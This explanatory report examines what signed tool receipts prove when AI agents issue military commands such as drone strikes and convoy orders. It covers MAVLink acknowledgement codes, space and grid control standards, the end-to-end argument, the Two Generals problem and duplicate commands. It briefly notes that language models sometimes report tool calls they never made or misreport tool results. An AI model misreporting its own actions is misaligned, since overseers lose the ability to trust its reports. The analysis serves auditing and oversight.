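# Signed tool receipts and physical effects in military operations

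## What a signed tool receipt records and what it leaves out

A signed tool receipt is a record that software makes each time an AI agent uses a tool. It holds the tool's name, fingerprints of the request and the reply, the time, and a cryptographic code that exposes later changes. Engineers have proposed several such designs since 2024, mostly for office work such as email, payments and database access. In that work the tool's reply often confirms the result, because the result is itself a change in a computer. The reply to a military command also comes from a server, but the result the commander wants depends on radio links, machines and people. Any of these can fail after the server has replied, so a receipt can be genuine in every field while the drone is still on the ground.

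A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called the runtime, lets it act. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, the runtime carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The tool usually sits behind an API (application programming interface), a fixed list of requests that one program will accept from another. An agent that "orders a drone to strike" only writes a few lines of structured text with a tool's name and some coordinates. The runtime sends them to a server, which replies, say, "accepted, task 4471".

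That reply is an acceptance, a message from the receiving system that the command is valid and that the system will attempt it. An execution report, if one comes, is a later message from the machine or person given the command, reporting that they carried it out. The physical effect is the change in the world that the command was meant to produce. An intermediary is any link, machine, unit or person between the system that issues the receipt and the effect.

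### Agents in military networks in 2026

Public accounts of present use show US forces employing agents mostly to read, sort and summarise. Specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, according to an official's interview relayed without independent confirmation in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). According to the same article, one app summarised diplomatic cables, and the command also used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. Army Cyber Command has agents at work on its networks, and its commanding general said in October that a human is in the loop on all of it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform,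 had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Officials also credit the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence feeds, with helping to find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, but Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, does not specify what language models contributed. None of these accounts describes an agent that itself orders a strike, a convoy or a battalion. Plans and trials go further. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions make decisions when they have lost contact with higher command, according to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian press summary of a US government audit. A Pentagon project named Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management,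 up to and including the steps of an attack. The Army also wants an agent that can attack enemy networks with little oversight, although Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) identifies no working tool.

### One receipt, field by field

Language models sometimes report tool calls they never made or misreport what a tool returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a signed receipt to address this. The model only requests a call. The runtime performs it, creates and stores the receipt, and then gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's number. The model never has access to the secret key used to sign the receipt. The table shows the receipt's fields, with a strike command in place of Basu's example, an email search.

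| Field | What it holds | For the strike command | Signature covers it, in Basu's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| id | A unique number for the receipt | A random identifier | Yes |
| tool_name | The tool that the runtime called | "strike_request" | Yes |
| input_hash | A hash of the request's parameters | Fingerprint of the drone's number and the coordinates | Yes |
| output_hash | A hash of the raw reply | Fingerprint of "accepted, task 4471" | Yes |
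| result_count | How many results came back | 1 | No |
| facts | Key values that the runtime extracts from the reply | Status: accepted | No |
| timestamp_ms | The time, in milliseconds | The time of the call | Yes |
| duration_ms | How long the call took | 150 milliseconds | No |
| signature | A code computed from the covered fields and the secret key | | |

A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can compute it from the data, but nobody can practicably recover the data from it, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the input hash where the agent sent the drone. Somebody must have kept the original request, and can then show that it matches the hash. The duration measures the exchange with the server, which takes 150 milliseconds in Basu's example. A drone needs minutes or hours to reach a target,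 so the record is complete before the physical part of the task has properly begun.

Basu writes that changing the result count breaks the signature, but the code computes the signature from only five fields, which include neither the count nor the extracted facts. Omitting the facts matters more here, because they include "status: accepted", the part a person would read. If someone has stored the raw reply, they can check it against the signed hash and extract the facts again. Otherwise, an edited status would pass as genuine.

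The signature is technically a message authentication code (HMAC-SHA256). The same secret key is used to create and check the code, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. This hardly matters inside a single runtime, but it is a serious problem if a headquarters wants to convince an outside inquiry. Other designs use public-key signatures, which can be checked without a secret key.

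### What the signature rules out

Signed receipts are useful because an agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. If the summary cites a made-up receipt for tasking a drone, a lookup shows that the receipt does not exist. If someone later changes the tool name, the time or either hash, the signature no longer matches. The runtime also makes exactly one receipt per call, so the ledger includes any calls missing from the summary.

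Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 91 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 4 percent of the clean scenarios. It caught 94.2 percent of invented tool calls, which is a little odd, since Basu describes that check as deterministic and doesn't explain the misses. More relevant here, 98.7 percent of the responses that the system graded "Fully Verified" were correct, and in most of the others, the tool's own output was wrong. The tools in this test were simulated, so the 1.3 percent doesn't show how often a real command system errs, but the same kind of failure can occur with real tools.

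The runtime computes the signature from whatever bytes the tool returned, whether they are true or false. Suppose the mission server uses a status table that is an hour old, and the drone has since crashed. The server replies "accepted", the runtime hashes the reply and signs the receipt, and every check succeeds. Basu says the design does not protect against a faulty or compromised tool, which yields a valid receipt over wrong data. Even when the tool makes no error, a reader can mistake a record that the server accepted the command for proof that the strike took place.

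In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that Basu's runtime sits on the agent's side, so its receipts are no defence against a dishonest or compromised operator. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt with its own key and publish it, encrypted, to a public log. An operator could then no longer invent a call that the service never received. Figuera concedes that a service can collude with the operator, and that an agent that bypasses the services leaves no receipts. For the strike command, the mission server would sign the receipt instead of the agent's runtime. The server is one step nearer to the target, but it can still attest only to the call, and the result field in Figuera's receipt takes the values "success", "error" and "denied".

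The same gap can arise without dishonesty. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026), a draft proposal that expired on 6 October 2026, describes a hypothetical case from industrial control. A working control system carries out a command to change a configuration, but the affected service then fails to restart because of a conflict over a shared resource. The party that gave the command already holds a confirmation of success from the dispatch stage. The proposed remedy is for the executing system to sign a further receipt after checking the restart. That is sensible for a computer that can inspect its own service, but a mission server has no comparable way to inspect a radar station two hundred kilometres away.

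### Three claims that a receipt does not establish

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) contains the clearest statement of the limit on what a receipt records. It proposes a receipt format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. SCITT is an IETF framework for signed statements that a public log can register. Reviewers pointed out in July 2026 that an earlier version used the phrase "real-world outcome" to cover three different claims, and the August version separates them.

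Prior authorization is the claim that a named, accountable person approved this exact action before it ran. A controller-reported outcome is the claim that an identified downstream system reported a final status for the request, as that system defines the status. Physical completion is the claim that an identified witness observed the intended effect, judged by a criterion set beforehand.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. A drone can destroy a target that nobody approved. A control station can report a task complete because the bomb left the rack, even though the bomb missed the target. If the radio link drops just after a hit, no report of the hit arrives. A single box marked "successful" would not distinguish these cases.

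Toraman's rule forbids anyone who produces a receipt from presenting it as evidence of any of the three claims, and software that verifies receipts must not assert any of them based on a receipt. If a user asks for one of these claims, the software must report that the receipt does not establish it. The rule allows other evidence in separate signed documents that refer back to the receipt, but the draft does not define a format for them.

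Toraman's receipt does not prove prior authorization. It has an optional field for the approver and the time of approval, but the issuer fills it in, so a valid signature shows only that the issuer wrote the entry. The issuer also chooses the receipt's timestamp, so the timestamp cannot prove that the approval came before the act.

The verdict is the field most open to misreading. One of its seven possible values is EXECUTED, which Toraman defines as meaning that the issuing system dispatched or attempted the action. It doesn't distinguish between the two, or indicate whether a controller accepted the request or anything happened afterwards. An officer who sees EXECUTED beside a strike task could easily think the strike took place. Each receipt also contains the hash of the previous one, which reveals deletions from the middle of a series but not from the end, where the latest command is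 recorded.

Toraman's text has no official standing. The IETF's tracker lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, and it expires on 16 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its prohibitions bind only those who choose to adopt them. But the argument does not depend on the draft's standing, because a system that signs a receipt at the moment of dispatch has no information about what happens afterward.

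### Three commands and what stands between receipt and effect

How much a receipt leaves out depends on the command. The three examples here are invented, and real chains of command and equipment vary, but each is an ordinary kind of military task.

An agent calls a strike tool with a drone's number and the coordinates of an enemy radar. The mission server finds the drone on its list and replies with a status code for "accepted", and the runtime signs the receipt. The command must still pass through the server's queue, the ground control station, the ground transmitter, a relay satellite or aircraft if the drone is over the horizon, and the drone's receiver. Where the rules require it, a human operator must also consent to weapon release. The strike then depends on the drone's flight computer, engine and control surfaces, the sensor that finds the radar, the release mechanism, and the munition's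 guidance, fuze and warhead. Even if all of this works, the strike will not disable the radar if the crew drove it away ten minutes earlier or the object at those coordinates was a decoy.

An agent calls a tool in a logistics system to send a convoy of twelve trucks carrying artillery shells from a depot to a brigade near the front. The tool returns an order number. The intermediaries between the call and the physical effect are the logistics system's message queue, the dispatcher at the transport unit, the network or radio that carries the order onward, the convoy commander, the depot crew who load the trucks, the drivers, the trucks and their fuel, the escort, the guards who control the route, the roads and bridges, and the soldiers who receive the load. The effect is that the brigade receives twelve truckloads of shells. The trucks can move without achieving this if they leave half empty,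 stop at a broken bridge, or deliver to the wrong unit.

An agent uses a messaging tool to order a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, to occupy a river crossing by dawn. The tool returns "delivered", which means that the message has reached the battalion's inbox. The message travels through the two headquarters' message servers and the network between them to a terminal in the battalion's command post, where the watch officer has to open it. The battalion commander then has to understand the order, believe that it is authentic and decide to obey it. The staff turn it into detailed instructions, which radios or runners carry to the companies. Company commanders, platoon leaders and soldiers then have to carry out those instructions, with whatever vehicles they have, for the battalion to hold the crossing at dawn. Most of these intermediaries are people, who may query, delay, misread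 or refuse the order, whereas many of the drone's intermediaries are machines that can at least transmit their own status. The agent's receipt would be the same if the watch officer had never opened the message.

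## What "accepted" means when software commands a machine

A drone answers a command in codes that engineers have defined in writing. In MAVLink, an open message format that links small drones to the ground control stations from which people fly them, those definitions don't quite settle what the reply "accepted" is evidence of, because the documents disagree. A particular military drone may use another protocol with other codes, but MAVLink is a good place to start because its documents are public and anyone can follow a command through them.

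### A MAVLink command, message by message

The ground station sends each command as a single message containing the drone's number, the number of the onboard component that should act, a command number, and up to seven parameters such as latitude, longitude and altitude. The message comes in two formats. COMMAND_INT includes the coordinate frame, so the drone can distinguish an altitude above sea level from an altitude above its take-off point. COMMAND_LONG has no field for the frame, and MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, which defines the exchange, warns that nobody can predict which frame the drone will use. A drone could accept such a command and fly to a height the sender did not intend.

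The drone's control software, called the flight stack, checks the command and returns an acknowledgement with the command number and a result code. Code 0 means "accepted". Codes 1 to 3 mean the command was refused because the drone is busy or not yet ready (1), the parameters are invalid (2), or the drone does not support the command (3). Code 4 means "failed", 5 means "in progress" and 6 means "cancelled".

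If no acknowledgement arrives, the ground station resends the command up to a set number of times, then stops. A counter in COMMAND_LONG increases with each repeat. The drone may still have received the command, since the radio link may have lost only the acknowledgement.

Most MAVLink commands receive only one acknowledgement. According to MAVLink, a drone that replies "accepted" has found nothing wrong with the command and is going to try to carry it out, but may not have finished doing so. This report has so far used "acceptance" in the same sense.

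For commands that take longer, the drone can send a series of acknowledgements, each with code 5 and either a percentage for progress or 255 if progress is unknown. When the operation ends, the drone sends a final acknowledgement with the code for accepted, failed or cancelled. If the acknowledgements stop before then, the ground station stops waiting and notifies the user if appropriate, though the drone may still be carrying out the command.

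MAVLink has no separate code for "completed", so a long-running command that succeeds ends with code 0, the same code that an ordinary command gets at the start. Code 0 after a series of progress reports means that the drone has finished, but otherwise it means that the drone will try to carry out the command. Someone who has only the last message cannot tell which meaning applies.

### Conflicting definitions of the same code

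Other documents give code 0 the stronger meaning throughout. MAVLink's own message catalogue describes the acknowledgement as including feedback on whether the drone executed the command. In Docs.rs' *MavResult*, a reference page for Rust programmers, code 0 means that the command is valid "and was executed". *VehicleCommandAck (UORB message)*, from the open-source flight stack PX4, defines the code as "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". A programmer who read only that page could reasonably log a takeoff as done while the drone was still on the ground.

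The stronger wording, "executed", is reasonable when a command only changes a setting, because the software can do the whole job before it replies. Hamish Willee took this view on MAVLink's mailing list in 2025, writing that a ground station need not check the flight mode after commanding a change, because it has the acknowledgement. But a takeoff also involves motors, propellers and air. If the flight stack replies before the climb, "executed" can only mean that the software has switched to its takeoff routine.

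MAVSDK, a library for controlling drones through ordinary function calls, handles this more carefully. Its landing function returns as soon as the drone confirms that it will land, and the guide leaves developers to monitor the landing separately. Yet an older MAVSDK reference page calls this acceptance SUCCESS. MAVSDK's *Actions (Take-off, Landing, Arming, etc)* notes that takeoff has no specific indicator of completion. Its sample code reads the altitude once a second until the drone reaches the target height. This is better evidence than the acknowledgement because it measures height rather than relying on a reply to the command.

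Sometimes a completion message means only that a set time has passed. PX4 can operate a gripper, a device that holds a package under the drone and releases it. Most grippers can't sense whether they are open, so PX4 waits for a set time and then treats the gripper as open. The forum post *PX4 command ACK and mission-completion mismatches in MAVLink handling* reports a worse case, in which PX4 accepts a mission step for operating a winch but has no code to carry it out. The quoted code counts the step as complete when an acknowledgement arrives or the time runs out. This is one user's reading of the source code, but it shows how a program can mark a step complete when nothing has moved.

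The acknowledgement can also leave it unclear which command the drone has accepted, because it repeats the command number but not the parameters and has no transaction number. David (2025), in *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, gives the example of a ground station that orders "Position" mode and immediately afterwards "Manual" mode. If the link drops some packets and one acknowledgement comes back, it could belong to either order. Another user on the thread pointed out that arming and disarming a drone share one command number, so the acknowledgement alone doesn't show which the drone accepted. Willee confirmed that MAVLink has no reliable way to tell such commands apart. He said a drone should handle one at a time and refuse the second as busy, which works if all the software involved follows the rule.

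### How a signed receipt inherits the ambiguity

Suppose a developer wants to let an agent fly a drone and writes a wrapper, a short program that presents MAVSDK's takeoff function to the agent as a tool. The agent's runtime calls the wrapper, the wrapper calls MAVSDK, and MAVSDK sends the MAVLink command. The drone replies with code 0. MAVSDK turns this into SUCCESS, and the wrapper returns "status: success". The runtime then hashes the wrapper's reply and signs a receipt of the kind Basu proposed.

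Every program in this sequence has worked as intended, but the signed record contains the word "success" when the drone reported only that it would attempt the command. The signature cannot show whether the drone was going to attempt the command or had completed it, because MAVSDK and the wrapper discarded that distinction before the runtime computed the hash.

Toraman's category of a controller-reported outcome doesn't fully remove the problem either, because it leaves the meaning of the status to the reporting system, and that meaning is in dispute here. A lone code 0 is not a final status under the Command Protocol page's definition, but it is a report of execution under PX4's explanation. An investigator would need to know which software version produced the code and which document the wrapper's developer had relied on.

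A better wrapper would not be hard to write. It could return every acknowledgement in the series with its raw code and time, along with the command's parameters and the flight stack version. It could also wait for an altitude reading and return it in a separate field. The receipt would then distinguish an attempt from a reported completion, although both reports would still come from the drone.

### Protocols that give each stage its own message

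Spacecraft engineers have long had to command machines that nobody can go and inspect. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry. ECSS (2016) defines separate reports for a command's acceptance, start, progress and completion, each with a success and a failure version. An acceptance report carries the request's identifier, so a controller can tell which of two similar commands the spacecraft accepted.

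The spacecraft checks a command in a fixed order. Routing software can first check that the command is intact and that its destination exists and is ready. If this check fails, the spacecraft sends a failed-routing report and discards the command. The program responsible for the command then runs its own checks, such as whether the service the command needs is available, and reports acceptance. Next, the service checks the command's pre-conditions and reports that execution has started. It checks the conditions for each step, if there are any, and reports progress. Finally, it checks the post-conditions and reports completion.

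The spacecraft must always report failure, but it reports success only if the ground has asked it to. An operator who has switched off success reports therefore has to infer success from the absence of a failure report, which could also mean that the transmitter is dead.

The value of a completion report depends on the post-conditions, which the mission's engineers write for each type of command. According to a note in ECSS's 2016 standard, a report of successful completion means only that the software has checked the post-conditions the engineers declared, not necessarily that execution succeeded. For a command to switch on a heater, a weak post-condition would be that the software has set the switch to "on". A stronger one would be that current is flowing through the heater. The report looks the same in both cases. The standard also allows commands with no post-conditions, and their completion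 reports rest on no final check.

A companion standard, ECSS (2025), adds a requirement that does not depend on these reports. Whenever the spacecraft can execute a command, the ground must be able to observe the command's effect in telemetry, the stream of measurements the spacecraft sends down. One example it gives is a hardware measurement that reaches the ground without intermediate processing. If a command loads a value into a register, a small piece of hardware memory, telemetry must report the exact value the register now holds.

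The 2025 standard also requires a positive acknowledgement when the effect was already in place before the command ran. This is convenient for an operator who only wants the heater on, but it means a positive reply does not show that the command caused anything. That can matter for a military command. If another aircraft destroyed the radar an hour ago, the radar is out of action whether or not the drone's strike succeeded.

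These reports may change. A draft revision of the 2016 standard lists a new approach to request verification among its main changes (ECSS, 2024). In October 2025, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, by the European Space Agency's Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025), still described the update as upcoming.

Electricity grids offer a second comparison. IEC 61850 is an international standard for communication between devices in substations, including the controllers that open and close circuit breakers, the large switches that connect or disconnect power lines. The standard offers two levels of control. ManualsLib's *Bay control REC650 2.2*, a product guide from the equipment maker ABB, explains that under "normal security" the controller evaluates the command but does not supervise the breaker's resulting position. Under "enhanced security" it also supervises the position and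 always ends the sequence with a CommandTermination message.

The name "Control with Enhanced Security" has misled people into thinking of cyber security. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) suggests "Control with Confirmed Feedback" as a better name.

ManualsLib's *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC*, another ABB manual, sets out the messages for a successful closing of a breaker:

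1. The operator's system selects the breaker, and the controller confirms the selection. While it lasts, no other system can operate that breaker.
2. The operator's system sends the command to operate, and the controller acknowledges it. This corresponds to MAVLink's lone code 0.
3. The breaker's position changes to 00, which means that it is neither open nor closed.
4. The position changes to 10, which means closed.
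5. The controller sends CommandTermination with a cause code of 0.

A failed sequence also ends with CommandTermination. The cause code distinguishes failure from success, so a wrapper that recorded only the message's arrival would report failures as successes.

The termination message depends on a position sensor in the breaker, which can be wrong. The message can also arrive later than the event it reports. NettedAutomation describes a spring-driven breaker whose position changes as soon as it trips open, but the controller delays the termination message until the spring has recharged. In that design, the message also means that the breaker is ready for another command, and its time is later than the moment the breaker opened.

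ECSS and IEC 61850 both tie the last message to a check of the result, which MAVLink does not require. They can do so because the result occurs in part of the machine itself, such as the heater in the spacecraft or the contacts in the breaker. The check does not confirm an intended effect outside the machine, so a closed breaker does not prove that the hospital at the end of the line has power.

### The end-to-end argument

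Computer scientists have a general account of why confirmation from an intermediate point is not enough. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) examined which functions belong in a network and which belong in the programs at its ends. They argued that the network cannot completely provide a function that depends on knowledge only those programs have, although a partial version may improve performance.

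Saltzer and colleagues' main example is a file transfer from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and hands it to the network, the network carries it in packets, and B writes it to its own disk. Errors can arise in the disks, the copying software, the memory or the network, and either computer can crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would eliminate only the network errors, so they propose a check at the end of the transfer. B reads the finished file back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A. A compares it with the checksum of the original and counts the transfer as successful only if the two match.

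"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes a real failure at MIT. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that join one local network to another. Programmers assumed that this made the whole transfer reliable. But about once in every million bytes, one gateway swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. Many of an operating system's source files passed through this gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though every hop had passed its check. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

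The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a confirmation whenever it delivered a message to a computer. This was of little use to applications, because a sender needs to know whether the recipient acted on the message, and much can go wrong between delivery and action. Only the receiving application can give that answer, which Saltzer and colleagues put as "I did it" or "I didn't".

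"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" considers an alternative in which the receiving computer, when it accepts a message, also takes responsibility for making sure that the application acts on it. A delivery receipt is then enough for some uses. It may not be enough where the application can fail or refuse to act, as a drone can.

The earlier acknowledgements are still useful. Saltzer and colleagues imagine a network that loses one message in 100. If the losses are independent, a file of 100 messages arrives whole with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and a file of 1,000 messages almost never does. Resending single messages saves a lot of time, though the final check is still necessary. Likewise, a ground station that gets no acknowledgement can resend the command within seconds. Otherwise, its operators might not find out until hours later that the drone never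 took off.

Applying the argument to a strike requires deciding what counts as the end. If the end is the drone, its report that it released the weapon is the "I did it" that the sender needs. But the file transfer required more than B's report that it had written the file. B had to read the result back, and A had to compare it with what A wanted. In a strike, the end that matters to the commander is the target. An enemy radar station will not report its own condition to the attacker, so somebody has to observe it from outside.

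### A ladder of acknowledgements

The stages in these protocols form a sequence of six steps, from a command waiting in a queue to an effect that an instrument has measured. The first five steps describe one machine's progress with a command, and the sixth describes the command's effect on the physical world.

| Rung | What has happened | MAVLink | ECSS | IEC 61850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | A system on the way holds the command for the machine | No message | No message | No message |
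| Delivered | The command has reached the machine | Any acknowledgement, even a refusal | Any acceptance report, even a failed one | Any reply, even a refusal |
| Accepted | The machine has found the command valid and will attempt it | Code 0 as the only reply | Acceptance report | Acknowledgement of the operate command |
| Started | The machine has begun to act | Code 5 | Start report | Position between open and closed |
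| Reported complete | The machine reports that it has finished | Code 0 after progress reports | Completion report | CommandTermination with cause code 0 |
| Measured | An instrument has measured the effect itself | Separate evidence, such as altitude after a takeoff | Telemetry that measures the effect directly | Separate evidence, such as voltage on the line |

A command can reach a high rung without leaving a message for each rung below. If the radio link fails after the drone receives the command, a satellite image may still show the wrecked radar, and that would establish the damage without the drone's completion report. But a completion report does not imply that the effect occurred, just as the careful checks on each hop at MIT did not imply that the files were intact.

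The strike receipt from the earlier example contains the reply "accepted, task 4471". The mission server had accepted the command, but the command was still in the server's queue and had not reached the drone. For the drone, the receipt therefore belongs on the first rung, although its wording suggests the third. Each intermediary has its own ladder, and a command that one has accepted may only be queued for the next.

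A tool that communicated directly with a MAVLink drone and waited for its reply could produce a receipt on a higher rung. A lone code 0 would put the receipt on the third rung, and a code 0 at the end of a long-running command would put it on the fifth, if the receipt preserved the messages needed to tell the two apart. To reach the sixth rung, someone would have to find out whether the radar still works, and neither the server nor the drone's acknowledgement contains that information.

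## Radio links: lost, late and repeated commands

A mission server usually hands each command to a message gateway, a computer that forwards messages from one network to another, such as a satellite link. Transmission can be delayed for hours if the link is busy, the satellite is below the horizon or more urgent messages are waiting. To keep the agent's tool call from hanging that long, the gateway stores the message in a queue and replies "accepted" at once. The server passes this reply to the agent's runtime, which signs it. The receipt is accurate, even though the command hasn't been transmitted yet. If the gateway's disk fails or an operator clears the queue before transmission, the command may be lost, but the receipt stays the same.

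A gateway could send a second notice when it transmits, but this would only show that a signal had left the antenna. To find out whether the drone received the command, the sender needs a reply, which usually has to cross the same unreliable link.

### Four things that can happen to one command

| What the link does | What the drone does | What the sender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the command | Nothing | Silence |
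| Delivers the command but loses the acknowledgement | Carries out the command | Silence |
| Delivers both | Carries out the command | An acknowledgement in the expected time |
| Delivers the command late | Carries it out late, perhaps after the plan has changed | Silence, then perhaps an acknowledgement that nobody expects any more |

Suppose the server waits ten seconds for an answer and none comes. The strike on the radar may never start, may already be under way, or may start in twenty minutes when a relay aircraft comes back into range. The server reports "timeout" in all three cases, and the signed receipts differ only in their number and time. Writing a wrapper that turns "timeout" into "failed" is the same kind of mistake as turning "accepted" into "success".

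### The Two Generals problem

The two sides cannot remove the doubt by acknowledging each other's acknowledgements, however many messages they exchange. Jim Gray described this problem in 1978, and it had appeared under another name in 1975, according to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020).

In Halpern and Moses's version, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

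General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot rely on B to attack, because the messenger may not have arrived. B sends back an acknowledgement but cannot tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but A would then have the same doubt about that message.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

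1. If no message arrives, B has not heard of the plan, so a coordinated attack is impossible.
2. Assume that k delivered messages are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 are.
3. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The generals' rule is that if one attacks, both do. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message never arrives.
5. The last message then makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption, so k + 1 messages are not enough either.

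Aspnes notes one exception, which is an outcome fixed in advance, such as an agreement to attack whatever happens.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. When the first message arrives, B knows of the plan, and when the acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B knows. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every level at once, which logicians call common knowledge.

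Most commands need only one acknowledgement. A commander who orders a strike wants to know that the drone has accepted the order, and the drone can do its job without confirmation that its acknowledgement arrived. The missing confirmation matters when two parties must each act only if the other does. For example, a group of aircraft may plan to cross the radar's coverage only if the drone attacks the radar, while the drone is to attack only if the aircraft are coming.

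Even then, commanders may not need certainty. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern points out that the classic problem leaves out what each outcome is worth to the generals. A general who is 99 percent sure that the other will attack might reasonably attack too, if attacking alone would mean losing only a few vehicles. But it is hard to establish that 99 percent, because the probability of losing a message is often hard to estimate. Congestion, for instance, can cause losses that are far from random.

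Adding randomness to the generals' procedure can also help. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study a method by Varghese and Lynch that uses a fixed number of rounds, R. One general secretly rolls a die with R sides and includes the result in every message. Each general counts the levels of knowledge that the delivered messages have built up, and attacks only if the count reaches the number on the die. The two counts never differ by more than one, so at most one result of the die can make the generals disagree. The chance of this is at most 1 in R, or 10 percent for ten rounds, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee better. The guarantee assumes that whoever blocks the messages chooses in advance which ones to block and cannot read them, which may not be true of a jammer that adapts to the traffic.

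### What resending achieves and what it risks

Simple repetition works well against ordinary interference. Suppose a link loses one message in five in each direction, and the losses are independent. A command and its acknowledgement both arrive with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If the ground station sends the command five times, the chance that the drone misses every copy is 0.2⁵, about 0.03 percent. The chance that the station receives no acknowledgement is 0.36⁵, about 0.6 percent.

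Those numbers depend heavily on the losses being independent. A hill, a broken antenna or a jammer can block all five attempts, so five copies sent within a minute may be little more likely to get through than one. A copy sent an hour later or over a different link improves the odds more. MAVLink describes its resending scheme as allowing "guaranteed delivery", but resending cannot guarantee delivery when something blocks every attempt.

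Resending can also make a machine carry out the same order twice. Suppose a server orders a launcher to fire one missile. The launcher fires, but the link loses the acknowledgement. Ten seconds later the server resends the order, and the launcher, which cannot recognise a repeat, fires a second missile. If the link loses one message in five, the order arrives but the acknowledgement is lost in 16 percent of first attempts (0.8 × 0.2). A repeated logistics order could likewise send out a second convoy of twelve trucks.

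The safest commands to repeat are idempotent, meaning that carrying them out twice has the same effect as carrying them out once. Designers can often make a command idempotent by naming the final state instead of the change, as in "fly at 500 metres" instead of "climb 100 metres". On the mailing-list thread that David started, Hamish Willee wrote that MAVLink commands are meant to be idempotent, so a drone can carry out a stream of repeats without considering its previous state.

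Idempotence does not protect against late copies that arrive out of order. If a drone receives "fly to A", then "fly to B", and then a delayed copy of "fly to A", it turns back towards A. Willee mentioned a partial defence in which a drone may reject a command whose sequence number is older than that of the last one it received.

### Command numbers and expiry times

A unique number on each command lets the receiver recognise a repeat. For example, a launcher keeps a list of the commands it has carried out, and if command 4471 arrives again, it resends its earlier reply without firing again.

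The scheme can fail if the launcher's computer loses power around the moment of firing. If it records the order as done but loses power before the missile leaves, it will reject the repeat and never fire. If it fires first and loses power before making the record, it will fire again when the repeat arrives. A database avoids this problem by storing the record and the change in a single step, but no software can undo a launch. After a restart, the launcher should therefore count the missiles in its tubes before it acts on a repeat.

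The sender also has to use the same number each time it resends a command. A gateway that resends a stored message does this automatically, but a language model that receives "timeout" may call the tool again, and an ordinary tool will treat that call as a new order with a new number. The launcher then has two valid orders, and the runtime has two genuine receipts for what was meant to be one launch. To avoid this, the runtime could assign one number to the task and attach it to every attempt.

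An expiry time stops a late order from starting a strike. For example, an order can include an instruction not to start after 06:00, and every gateway and machine on the way discards it after that time. If all the equipment follows this rule, then once 06:00 has passed, plus a margin for clock differences, the sender can rule out a delayed copy starting a new strike. The drone may still have started before 06:00 without its acknowledgement reaching the sender, so expiry alone does not make it safe to send a new order.

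These measures control how often a machine obeys an order, but some acts have a further effect every time they happen. Each missile fired, mine laid or bomb dropped uses up a munition and can cause new damage, and a second strike may hit medics who came to help after the first. A second convoy takes trucks and shells that another brigade may need. Orders to move are easier to make safe to repeat, because they can name a destination instead of a distance. Repeating "advance two kilometres" is dangerous, but a battalion that already holds the river crossing can obey "occupy the crossing" by staying there.

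Rewording the command does not solve the problem for weapons. "Ensure that the radar is out of action" is idempotent only if somebody observes the target before each shot to check whether the radar is still working. A command number cannot provide that observation.

### Jamming and fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine give some idea of how often drones fail when an opponent interferes with their radio signals, but none of the available figures isolates the rate of lost commands. In July 2026, Ukraine's 413th Raid Regiment said that its electronic warfare operators had neutralised 696 Russian drones in 19 days, according to Antena 3's *Armata ucraineană a distrus 696 de drone rusești fără să tragă*. These were 646 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, and 50 Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type. This is the unit's own claim, and it omits the number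 of drones that got past, so the percentage stopped is unknown.

The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reported that the share of Russian Shahed-type drones "lost" to electronic warfare had risen to 45 percent in October and November 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. Shaheds are long-range attack drones that mostly navigate to a fixed target by satellite. Jamming often disrupts that navigation, so the figure is weak evidence of how often commands are lost on the way to a drone.

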